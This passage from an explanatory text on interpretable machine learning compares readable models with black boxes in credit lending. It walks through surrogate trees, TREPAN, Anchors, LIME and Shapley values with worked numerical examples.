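Billa and colleagues made the broadest comparison of readable models. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities (regression) on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes/no outcomes (classification) on 79 datasets. They limited the trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

In regression, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was in the next tier, but the difference between its scores and the EBM's wasn't statistically significant. Single trees and plain linear models were in the bottom tier. The order was fairly predictable from properties of the data, such as how close it was to linear, and mostly held when the test cases had a different range of outcomes from the training cases.

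In classification, which is the lender's problem, the ranking of models varied from dataset to dataset, although the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best model from a dataset's size, class balance and other properties, and mostly failed. A lender would therefore have to train several readable models and compare them on its own validation data. The more flexible methods generally needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as simple ones.

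*TabArena* (2025) compares readable models with black boxes on a benchmark of 51 datasets, and it continues to add new models. It rates them by Elo, the chess rating system, based on which model does better on each dataset. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published a recent version of the full ranking in *TabAbax*. They work for a company whose own model is in the ranking, though not among the four below. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error on each dataset was than the listed model's, on average.

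| Model | Readable? | Elo | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost | No | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1,859 | 7.6% |

CatBoost is a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees that each use many features. By the usual Elo formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets. The difference in error is modest, however, and the EBM is much closer to CatBoost than to the linear model. The EBM does worse in regression, where it trails CatBoost by 371 Elo points, so the models it beat to come first in the regression tests of Billa and colleagues were fairly weak.

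TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, pretrained on a huge number of other tables. A user gives it the labelled training cases along with the new ones, without fitting a model to them. It should beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets. People who last compared the options when boosted trees were the best alternative would now underestimate how much accuracy they give up by choosing a readable model.

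The benchmark doesn't include single decision trees, but *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares a single tree and logistic regression with XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, on seven datasets, using the F1 score averaged over the classes. On a set of 1,000 German loans, logistic regression scored 0.701, the tree 0.645 and XGBoost 0.716. On five of the seven datasets, the better of the two readable models came within 0.05 of XGBoost. On the other two, which involve classifying forest types and phases of hand gestures, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower.

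*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the older methods at 0.750. In a separate experiment on six large datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, logistic regression scored 0.716, CatBoost 0.770 and TabPFN-3 0.783. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaults until only one loan in 400 had defaulted, logistic regression (0.689) did slightly better than CatBoost (0.683), while TabPFN-3 still scored highest at 0.718.

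Logistic regression also predicted overall default rates best. Its average predictions were off by 0.08 percentage points across the 14 datasets, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every one, by 1.42 points on average. A lender could correct this by recalibrating TabPFN-3. But the study didn't test EBMs or single trees, so it probably overstates what a lender would lose by choosing the best readable model.

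### Rudin's argument for readable models

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

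Part of Rudin's case is that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and the lender could use the explanation as its model. This argument works well against surrogates for a whole model but less well against explanations of a single decision. The rule "Anyone with a missed payment is refused" is exactly true of the lending model, and it is much shorter than the model because it doesn't reproduce the scores. In principle, such a rule could also be exactly true of a black box, although proving it may be very hard.

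Rudin also disputes that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. She argues that when the data is a table of meaningful features, the differences between methods are often small, and developers who can read their model notice and fix mistakes in the data. Benchmarks like TabArena can't measure the benefit of those fixes, because they compare algorithms on fixed datasets. Her claim that the differences are small looks weaker than it did in 2019. A gap of 0.05 in AUROC may be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and a more accurate model would also benefit some of the people the lender would otherwise wrongly refuse. Still, the weaker proposal seems easy to defend, because the gap varies so much between datasets that a lender can't know how much accuracy it would give up with a readable model until it trains one.

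Readable models can have serious faults too. Vidal and Ferry quote Rudin and colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws". Amsterdam, for example, found bias in a readable model it built to screen welfare applications. Readers can see such a flaw only if they know what to look for.

One common objection to relying on readable models is that they work poorly on images and text. A decision tree might test whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3, which is easy to read but doesn't tell a person anything useful about the image. Rudin's claim about the accuracy of readable models mainly concerns tabular data, and for images she favours neural networks designed to be interpretable.

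The second is that a tree or rule list can be too large to read. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) cite experiments with human readers as evidence that rule sets become unintelligible above a complexity of about 50. Their own method, which their company sells, learns compact rules. One of their models predicts heart disease with a complexity of 15 and an AUROC of 0.91. Size matters less when explaining a single decision. Each path in the 1,024-leaf tree has at most 10 conditions, so an applicant could still read the path for her own decision even though no auditor could take in the whole tree.

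The third objection is that the features themselves may be opaque. If the lender's scorecard gives 40 points for a good credit-bureau score, the applicant can follow the addition but not the calculation behind the bureau's number. Similarly, when a dataset had more than 99 features, Baesens and colleagues first combined them into at most 99 weighted mixtures. Logistic regression on those mixtures still has one weight for each input, but the inputs no longer correspond to facts about a borrower.

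The model built by Elhadri and colleagues has a less obvious form of this problem. It is a neural network that learns its own features and adds them up with visible weights, and they describe it as fully interpretable. To find out what a learned feature means, they collect the training cases that activate it strongly and fit a rule to them. One rule, for a feature learned from US census data, is "female, aged 18 or under, working 24 hours a week or less", but it covers only 24% of the cases that strongly activate the feature. For some features, the method finds no rule. Readers can see how the model combines its features, but they have to rely on a post-hoc explanation of what each feature means, and that explanation may not be faithful to the model.

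Tabular foundation models raise the same issue. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. Accuracy on 55 datasets stayed about the same. A lender could then see which past borrowers counted most towards a score, but not why, because the earlier layers of the network determine the weights.

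### Trees that hand hard cases to a black box

A lender can use different kinds of models for different applicants. Schwartz and colleagues study partially interpretable trees, in which each leaf either gives an answer or passes the case to a black box. The tree's rules always determine which cases go to the black box, so anyone can read why a given case went there.

Their training objective adds a charge *λ* for every case that the tree hands over. A leaf should hand over its cases if

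(black box's errors in the leaf) + *λ* × (cases in the leaf) < (errors from giving everyone the more common outcome)

Of the 10 borrowers with a missed payment and a high income, half repaid, so any single prediction for this leaf is wrong for 5 of them. If a black box is wrong for only 2 and *λ* is 0.1, the penalty for sending them to the black box is 2 + (10 × 0.1) = 3. This is less than 5, so they should be sent. If the lender values readability more and sets *λ* at 0.4, the penalty rises to 2 + (10 × 0.4) = 6, and the leaf's own prediction should be used instead.

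Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to build such trees. One uses exact search, another changes CART's splitting formula to take the black box into account, and the simplest trains an ordinary CART tree and then applies the rule above to its leaves. The three methods' overall scores, averaged over 15 real datasets, were within 0.6 percentage points of each other, so the simplest is usually good enough. The simplest method should do worse when the black box is much better on some kinds of case than others, and it did do worse on artificial data with that property.

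Keeping more cases in the tree also reduced accuracy only slightly. With the simplest method, accuracy averaged 85.4% when the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the cases itself and 83.9% when it had to handle at least three quarters.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried the idea on photographs of 200 bird species. One neural network detects 112 concepts that a person would understand, such as the colour of a wing, and a tree of depth 8 uses them to name the species or pass the photograph to another network. The combined system was as accurate as a standard model that uses a small neural network in place of the tree, and the tree named the species itself in 57% of cases. The researchers call these cases fully explained, but the tree explains only how the concepts led to the species, not how the first network detected the concepts.

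Partially interpretable trees send the cases that simple rules handle badly to a black box. This is awkward in lending, because those cases are often the borderline applicants who have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Our applicant is in the leaf most likely to be sent on. She would learn that her application went to a black box because she has a missed payment and a high income, but not why the black box refused her.

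### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin expects an accurate interpretable model to exist in many cases because many different models usually fit a dataset with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect in 2001, and Vidal and Ferry see it as an opportunity to choose a model that is also fairer or easier to read.

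Equally accurate models can give different outputs for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. The 100 loans above contain an example. Model A refuses anyone with a missed payment, while Model B refuses anyone who has a lower income and either a missed payment or a short credit history.

| Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, lower income | 3 | 8 | Refuse | Refuse |
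| Missed payment, high income | 5 | 5 | Refuse | Approve |
| No missed payment, lower income, short history | 5 | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Everyone else | 67 | 2 | Approve | Approve |

Each model refuses 21 people, 8 of whom repaid and 13 of whom defaulted. Both are right on 85 of the 100 loans and make the same number of each kind of error, so they still tie if defaults are weighted more heavily than lost customers. But they disagree about 20 people, including our applicant, whom Model A refuses and Model B approves.

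Both models are short enough to read, which makes it easy to see whom the choice affects, but the lender still needs some other basis for choosing. An exact search with *γ* = 0.01 would pick Model A, which has two leaves and an objective value of 0.17, over Model B, which has four leaves and a value of 0.19. Our applicant would then be refused partly because the lender prefers smaller trees, which has nothing to do with whether she would repay. Her decision path would not reveal this, since it describes only the model that the lender chose. A later section discusses whether this gives her grounds for an appeal.

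## Extracting rules from a model that cannot be read

A lender that already relies on a black-box model may not want to replace it. Its staff can still try to extract readable rules, because they can use the model to label as many test cases as they want. They can look for rules that describe the whole model or only one decision, and for some kinds of model the rules can be exact.

### Training a tree on a black box's outputs

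The usual description of a whole model is a global surrogate tree. Staff collect a set of cases, run the black box on them, and grow a decision tree using the black box's outputs in place of the true outcomes. They then measure the tree's fidelity on cases they didn't use to grow it. Vidal and Ferry write the goal as finding the surrogate *g* that minimizes

*L*(*g*, *h*) + *λR*(*g*)

where *h* is the black box, *L* measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and *λR* penalizes complexity, like the leaf penalty in the previous section. A limit on the tree's depth does a similar job.

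Suppose an outsider can't see the lender's model but can use it to label the 100 training loans from the previous section. The model refuses all 21 borrowers with a missed payment and approves the other 79. Splitting on missed payments now reduces the Gini impurity to zero, whereas with the true outcomes it only fell to 0.227. A surrogate tree fitted to these labels therefore stops at two leaves and matches every decision. If the outsider records the model's scores instead of its decisions, the tree needs four leaves and reproduces the lender's table.

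A small tree rarely matches a larger model this closely, and the match varies from leaf to leaf. State and colleagues define the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the model gives the same output as the leaf. For a refused applicant, the fidelity at her own leaf matters more than the average for the tree.

### TREPAN

An ordinary tree runs short of data near the bottom. Only 10 of the 100 loans combine a missed payment with a high income, which is too few to choose another split reliably. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem for surrogates with an algorithm called TREPAN, which generates extra cases and has the network label them. It works as follows:

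1. Label the training cases with the network's outputs and put them all in one leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could improve fidelity most, by multiplying the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those that it gets wrong. A leaf that 10% of cases reach with 60% fidelity (0.04) comes before one that 30% reach with 90% fidelity (0.03).
3. Generate new cases that meet every condition on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases to choose a split from.
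4. Pick the best split. It can combine conditions, as in "at least two of: missed payment, lower income, short credit history".
5. Leave a leaf alone once it is about 95% certain that at least 95% of its cases get the same output. Stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that they trained on the true outcomes.

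| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference for promoters wasn't statistically significant. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for insurance costs did worse than a linear model trained on the true costs. TREPAN's extra cases may explain the difference, since trees need much more data than linear models. TREPAN's trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 used 155 splits and TREPAN used 10, though TREPAN's splits were more complicated. TREPAN's weakest result was on promoters, where the tree's prediction differed from the network's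 in about one case in seven.

TREPAN ignores the inside of the network, but other methods use it. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) tests one such method on two synthetic datasets. The method first fits rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer, such as "if node 0 is at most −0.37, the answer is 0". It then fits rules that use the previous layer to predict whether node 0 will be at most −0.37, and continues back to the input features. The rules show which internal nodes matter, but a reader has to follow a chain of them to get from the features to the output.

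### NeuroRule

Recent work has also replaced the tree with other kinds of rules. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve sets of if-then rules. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombines and mutates the ones that best match a neural network's outputs. When several rules apply to a case, their outputs are combined by weighted vote, and a default rule handles cases that no other rule covers.

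The researchers tested NeuroRule on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. They trained each network only on typical cases, defined as the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and tested it on other typical cases and on the extreme ones they had left out. They also tried evolving rules without the original data, using synthetic cases with each feature drawn at random from its range. Averaging their results over the three datasets and three cutoffs gives these accuracies:

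| Model | Typical cases | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.4% | 77.5% |
| Rules evolved from the true outcomes | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| NeuroRule with original data | 84.4% | 82.5% |
| NeuroRule with synthetic data | 80.6% | 80.2% |

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors in the recorded outcomes, which makes its predictions better than the raw data for evolving rules. The advantage is small, however, and it disappears with synthetic data. A lender that buys a model without its training data would therefore not have this advantage.

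The table shows accuracy but not fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. In the heart disease test with the 95% cutoff, NeuroRule was right on 85.7% of extreme cases and the network on 71.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of them. The rules would be a better replacement for the network on extreme cases in this test, but they explain it less well than rules that copied its mistakes would.

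NeuroRule's rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions when the program selected only for agreement with the network. When it also selected for brevity, they averaged between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy on typical cases was about the same, at 84.7%. It therefore makes sense to try a strict size limit first and relax it only if agreement with the network drops.

### Converting a forest into one tree

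If the black box is made of trees, a single tree can reproduce it exactly. Suppose a lender uses three small trees and follows the majority. One refuses applicants with a missed payment, another refuses those with a lower income, and the third refuses those with a short credit history. An equivalent tree tests missed payments, then income, and then credit history if the first two disagree. It always gives the same decision and has six leaves, the same as the three small trees together.

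The method works for larger ensembles because trees use a limited number of thresholds. Together, the thresholds for all features divide the possible applicants into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same votes. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) search for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble in every cell. Their algorithm tries a split, finds the best tree for each side, and stores the results so that it never solves the same region twice.

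The difficulty is the number of cells. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce 10<sup>10</sup> cells and about 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble. Their shortcuts avoid most of the regions in practice, but the running time still grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version keeps the outputs identical but does not search for the smallest tree, and its trees had about 20% more leaves on average.

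Even the smallest tree equivalent to a forest may be too large to read. In an experiment on six datasets, forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each had 51 leaves on average, while the shallowest equivalent trees averaged 567. The one for breast cancer had 2,279. Choosing the tree with the fewest leaves instead of the least depth reduced the average to 227, which is still a lot to read for such small forests.

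Many of those leaves describe cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training cases on only one side, the average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33 and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. Vidal and colleagues consider exact conversion typically unachievable for neural networks.

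### Anchors

An applicant who wants to know about her own refusal doesn't need rules for the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that finds an if-then rule for one decision. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always leads to the same decision, so it is a sufficient reason with a small allowance for exceptions. Two numbers describe it:

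- **Precision** is the share of cases meeting the conditions that get the same decision as the applicant.
- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that meet the conditions.

In the lending example, the rule "missed payment, so refuse" has a precision of 100%. Its coverage is the share of applicants with a missed payment, which is 21% if they resemble the applicants for the 100 loans. Adding the condition "high income" keeps the precision at 100% but lowers the coverage to 10%, so the shorter rule is better.

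The algorithm starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of our applicant's feature values: a missed payment, a high income and a short credit history. The algorithm estimates each candidate's precision by generating cases that meet the condition and running the model on them. On the 100 loans, "high income" has a precision of 20%, because the model refuses 10 of the 50 high earners. "Short credit history" can't exceed 68%, because the model approves at least 10 people with a short history and refuses only 21 people in total. Only "missed payment" passes the usual threshold of 95%.

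With more features, the algorithm has to keep adding conditions, and testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many queries. It therefore uses most of its samples to test the leading candidates and those that might still beat them. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step because the best single condition may not be part of the best pair. It returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

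One anchor for a model of 400 boosted trees that classified Lending Club loans was "if the FICO score is 649 or less, predict a bad loan". Anchors for that model each applied to 28% of test loans on average, with 99% precision. For a similar model that predicted re-arrest, each anchor applied to only 5% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict what models would do, and to answer only when they were very confident. On income data, students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the questions and got them all right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. Anchors seem to have helped mainly by showing people when not to guess. On the re-arrest data, though, students who had seen one explanation of either kind got about 98% of their answers right.

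Anchors work badly for borderline cases. For a man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve feature values. Such a rule applies to few other people and reveals little except that he was close to the cutoff. The Alan Turing Institute also warns that the method has to divide continuous features such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. (A later section covers a proof that anchors can be uninformative.)

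### Rules for cases that don't occur

Any method that generates its own cases must choose where to sample. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it may create a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history. The black box will still give an output for this case, but no training data has constrained that output. A surrogate can then use up its few splits on behavior that no real applicant will encounter. Kodavanti and colleagues think this is why their rules did worse with synthetic data.

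Counting the real cases that reach each leaf reveals rules that rest mainly on synthetic cases. Fidelity that is much higher on synthetic cases than on real ones is another sign of this problem. Anchors for tabular data reduce the risk by fixing the values in the rule and copying the rest of the row from a real case. However, staying close to real cases leaves the rules untested for unusual applicants.

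### Groups that the rules describe badly

A surrogate with 90% fidelity could agree with the black box on 76 of 80 applicants in one group (95%) but only 14 of 20 in another (70%). In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in data on income, bar exams, intensive care and re-arrest. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and in the worst case a group's fidelity was 21% below the average. Giving more weight to low-fidelity groups during training reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

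These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination. If the six errors in the smaller group are all people whom the black box refuses and the surrogate approves, the surrogate overstates that group's approval rate by 30 percentage points. A company could choose a surrogate for this reason. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes this practice as presenting a high-fidelity surrogate that is much less unfair than the black box. Auditors can detect the problem by measuring fidelity separately for each group and comparing approval rates under both models.

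A global surrogate can also miss a small region that doesn't match any group the auditor thought to check. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends also fitting local surrogates, reporting where they disagree with the global one, and flagging the regions where the global one is unreliable.

### Different trees from different samples

Two splits may be almost equally good. If missed payments and a low credit-bureau score usually occur together, a tree built from one sample may split first on missed payments, while a tree built from another may split first on the bureau score. The first split affects every split below it, so two trees with similar fidelity can lead to different reasons for the same applicant.

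Growing the tree again on fresh samples shows whether its splits depend on the sample. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) keep generating cases at each split until a statistical test indicates that a new sample would lead to the same choice. To reduce the chance of a different choice from 20% to 5%, the lender needs about four times as many cases. When two splits are nearly tied, the number needed can become impractical, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum and use the split that is ahead at that point.

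Measuring a surrogate's fidelity does not replace checking its stability across samples. In tests of linear surrogates, *φ-Table* (2025) found moderate fidelity on both concrete-strength and California housing data, but the surrogate's weights were stable across samples only for concrete. Zhou and colleagues argue that instability matters less if the lender uses the tree itself to make decisions, because the tree is then the real basis for those decisions, even if chance partly determined its shape. If the black box still makes the decisions, a reason that changes with the sample is weak evidence of how it reached them.

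## Scoring the features behind one decision with LIME and Shapley values

An applicant can learn from a rule which conditions led to her refusal, but not how much each one mattered. A borderline case may also have no short rule, as with the man whose anchor needed nine of his twelve feature values. A feature attribution instead gives each feature a number for how much it mattered. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for computing these numbers, and in their basic forms both work on any black-box model.

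### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea behind it is that even a complicated model may behave roughly like a straight line if we look only at cases close to the one we want to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Make altered copies of the case. For a text, delete random words. For a photograph, grey out random patches.
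2. Run the black box on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most *K* features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model *g* that minimizes

Σ<sub>z</sub> *π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *x* is the case, *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is a list of 1s and 0s showing which words or patches the copy kept. The penalty Ω(*g*) is zero if *g* uses *K* features or fewer and infinite if it uses more. The closeness weight is

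*π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

where *D* is a measure of distance and *σ* is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance *σ* gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick *K* features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

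The 1s and 0s limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The sepia tone is in every patch, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label.

### The width of the neighbourhood

Someone has to choose *σ*, and the choice can reverse the explanation. For example, a model with a single feature might output *f*(*x*) = *x* for values up to 5 and 20 − 3*x* above that. The output peaks at 5, then falls three times as fast as it rose. We want to explain the output at *x* = 4.

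An unweighted line fitted at the whole numbers from 3 to 5 has a slope of +1, so a higher *x* seems to raise the output. Widening the range to 0 to 8 changes the slope to −1/3, so a higher *x* seems to lower it. LIME's weights give a slope between these two values. With all nine points and the formula above, the slope is +0.83 when *σ* is 1, +0.09 when *σ* is 2 and −0.16 when *σ* is 3.

The narrow line is correct for small changes, because *x* = 4 is on the rising part. But going from 4 to 6 lowers the output from 4 to 2, while the narrow line predicts a rise. The right width depends on how large a change the reader has in mind, which LIME cannot determine.

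A poor fit gives some warning that a line is unreliable. The narrow line passes exactly through its three points, so its R-squared is 1, while the wide line's is 0.11. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can estimate this fit and show it to the user. But a good fit in a narrow neighbourhood is no evidence about cases outside it.

### LIME's fidelity to complex models

LIME's linear surrogate often fits realistic models poorly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained the outputs of neural networks with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. They compared ordinary LIME with versions that use a decision tree or their own proposal, a tree with gradual splits, instead of the linear model. Fidelity below is the R-squared between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on altered copies of a case. Stability is the average similarity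 between explanations when the procedure is repeated with new random copies, where 1 means identical proportions.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, tree | Fidelity, gradual tree | Stability, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

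The linear version scored below 0.6 on six of the eight datasets. Its stability was nearly perfect on all eight, so anyone who reran LIME to check a poor explanation would have got the same one.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also added hidden layers one at a time, and report that with three or more, the linear version's R-squared often fell below 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the networks had four hidden layers and the lowest average was 0.24. How steeply R-squared falls probably depends on details of the networks or the sampling, but a decline makes sense because a deeper network's output can curve more within the same neighbourhood.

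They conclude that linear surrogates are the problem, but their comparison suggests that sampling matters too. GLIME, a variant that keeps the linear model but draws its copies differently, reached 0.83 on the breast cancer data, higher than the gradual tree. Part of such a gain can come from using a smaller neighbourhood, which is easier to fit with a line, as the example with the peak at 5 shows. Fidelity scores for two versions of LIME are therefore comparable only if both cover the same range of cases.

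### Shapley values

SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, when some players contribute more alongside certain others. He proposed imagining the players joining one at a time, recording how much each adds to the payoff, and averaging each player's additions over every possible order.

In the lending model, the features are the players. We start from the reference applicant, who has no missed payment, a lower income, a long credit history and a score of 80. We then switch features to our applicant's values until we reach her score of 50. A set of switched features is called a coalition, and three features give eight possible coalitions.

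| Features switched to our applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Missed payment | 20 |
| High income | 80 |
| Short history | 60 |
| Missed payment, high income | 50 |
| Missed payment, short history | 20 |
| High income, short history | 60 |
| All three | 50 |

Write *v*(*S*) for the score of coalition *S*, and *n* for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

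*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every coalition that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features it is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it has one feature and 1/3 when it has two. For the missed payment, this gives

1/3 × (20 − 80) + 1/6 × (50 − 80) + 1/6 × (20 − 60) + 1/3 × (50 − 60) = −35

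The same calculation gives +15 for the high income and −10 for the short history. The three contributions add up to −30, which equals 50 − 80.

Credit history gets a Shapley value of −10 even though the applicant's decision path never tests it. The value comes from coalitions without the missed payment, where switching to a short history lowers the score from 80 to 60. The history switches before the missed payment in half of the six orders, so its average contribution is half of −20, or −10. This value is a correct part of the comparison between two people, but it doesn't correspond to any step the model took in scoring her.

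### Reading a contribution as a prediction

The same number would also be misleading as advice, because her score would still be 50 if she waited until she had a long credit history. Her income's contribution of +15, by contrast, understates its effect, because she would lose 30 points with a lower income.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how a doctor could make this mistake. A model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22. On a plot of many patients, the SHAP values for age rise to about zero at 53. The doctor might infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older. That inference is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature has its own separate effect. The paper shows a patient for whom the plot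 rises with age while the predicted risk falls. This happens because changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

Even similar patients may not have similar SHAP values. In another of their examples, patients of almost the same age had values with opposite signs.

Their remedy is to publish a band alongside the SHAP value. They take the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, vary the age of each one, and record how the prediction changes. The band runs from the smallest change to the largest. If it is narrow, the doctor can read the plot in the natural way. If it is wide, the doctor can learn little from the plot about what would happen at a different age. Drawing the band requires access to the model, so the company that supplies the explanation would have to do it.

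### The axioms behind SHAP

Averaging over orders is only one way to divide the 30 points. A lender could switch the features in one fixed order, for example the missed payment, then income, then history, which gives −60, +30 and 0. These also add up to −30. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only division with four properties, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as follows:

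- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same contribution.
- **Uninformativeness:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

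In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP with a different list of required properties. The contributions must add up correctly, missing features must get zero, and the contributions must be consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its contribution must not fall. They claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties, and that symmetry follows from them.

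*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows with a counterexample that the claim about symmetry is wrong. The fixed order above also shows why. It satisfies all three of their properties, but if two features are interchangeable, it gives the credit to whichever comes first. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is again the only solution once symmetry is also required.

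The theorem gives a unique way to divide the points once we have the eight coalition scores, but it doesn't determine how to get those scores when the reference is a whole population. This is the main criticism in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), which finds that several methods in use all compute "the" Shapley value but give different results because they fill in the absent features differently.

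### Choosing the reference population

SHAP software usually compares a case with many reference cases, called background data, and averages the results. The contributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average background score. Our applicant's contributions depend heavily on which background data the lender picks. The table assumes each kind of applicant in the background data is equally common.

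| Background | Average score | Missed payment | High income | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference applicant only | 80 | −35 | +15 | −10 |
| The four kinds of approved applicant | 70 | −22.5 | +7.5 | −5 |
| All eight kinds of applicant | 52.5 | −11.25 | +11.25 | −2.5 |
| The four kinds of refused applicant | 35 | 0 | +15 | 0 |

When she is compared with other refused applicants, her missed payment contributes nothing, because they all have one too. When she is compared with everybody, the missed payment exactly cancels out her high income. All four rows are correct, and a lender that wanted to play down the missed payment could choose the last row.

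Approved applicants are the natural comparison for somebody asking why the lender refused her. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) similarly calls it arbitrary to use the whole training set as the background. In its example, that choice makes a rejected person's feature look "protective" against rejection. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask for an explanation already have some other outcome in mind, and tries to fit the reference to that outcome.

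Running a model on every past applicant is slow, so the software draws a sample of background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different samples can give different explanations of the same output from the same model. At a minimum, a lender that reports SHAP values should say who is in the background sample and keep it, so that others can reproduce the numbers.

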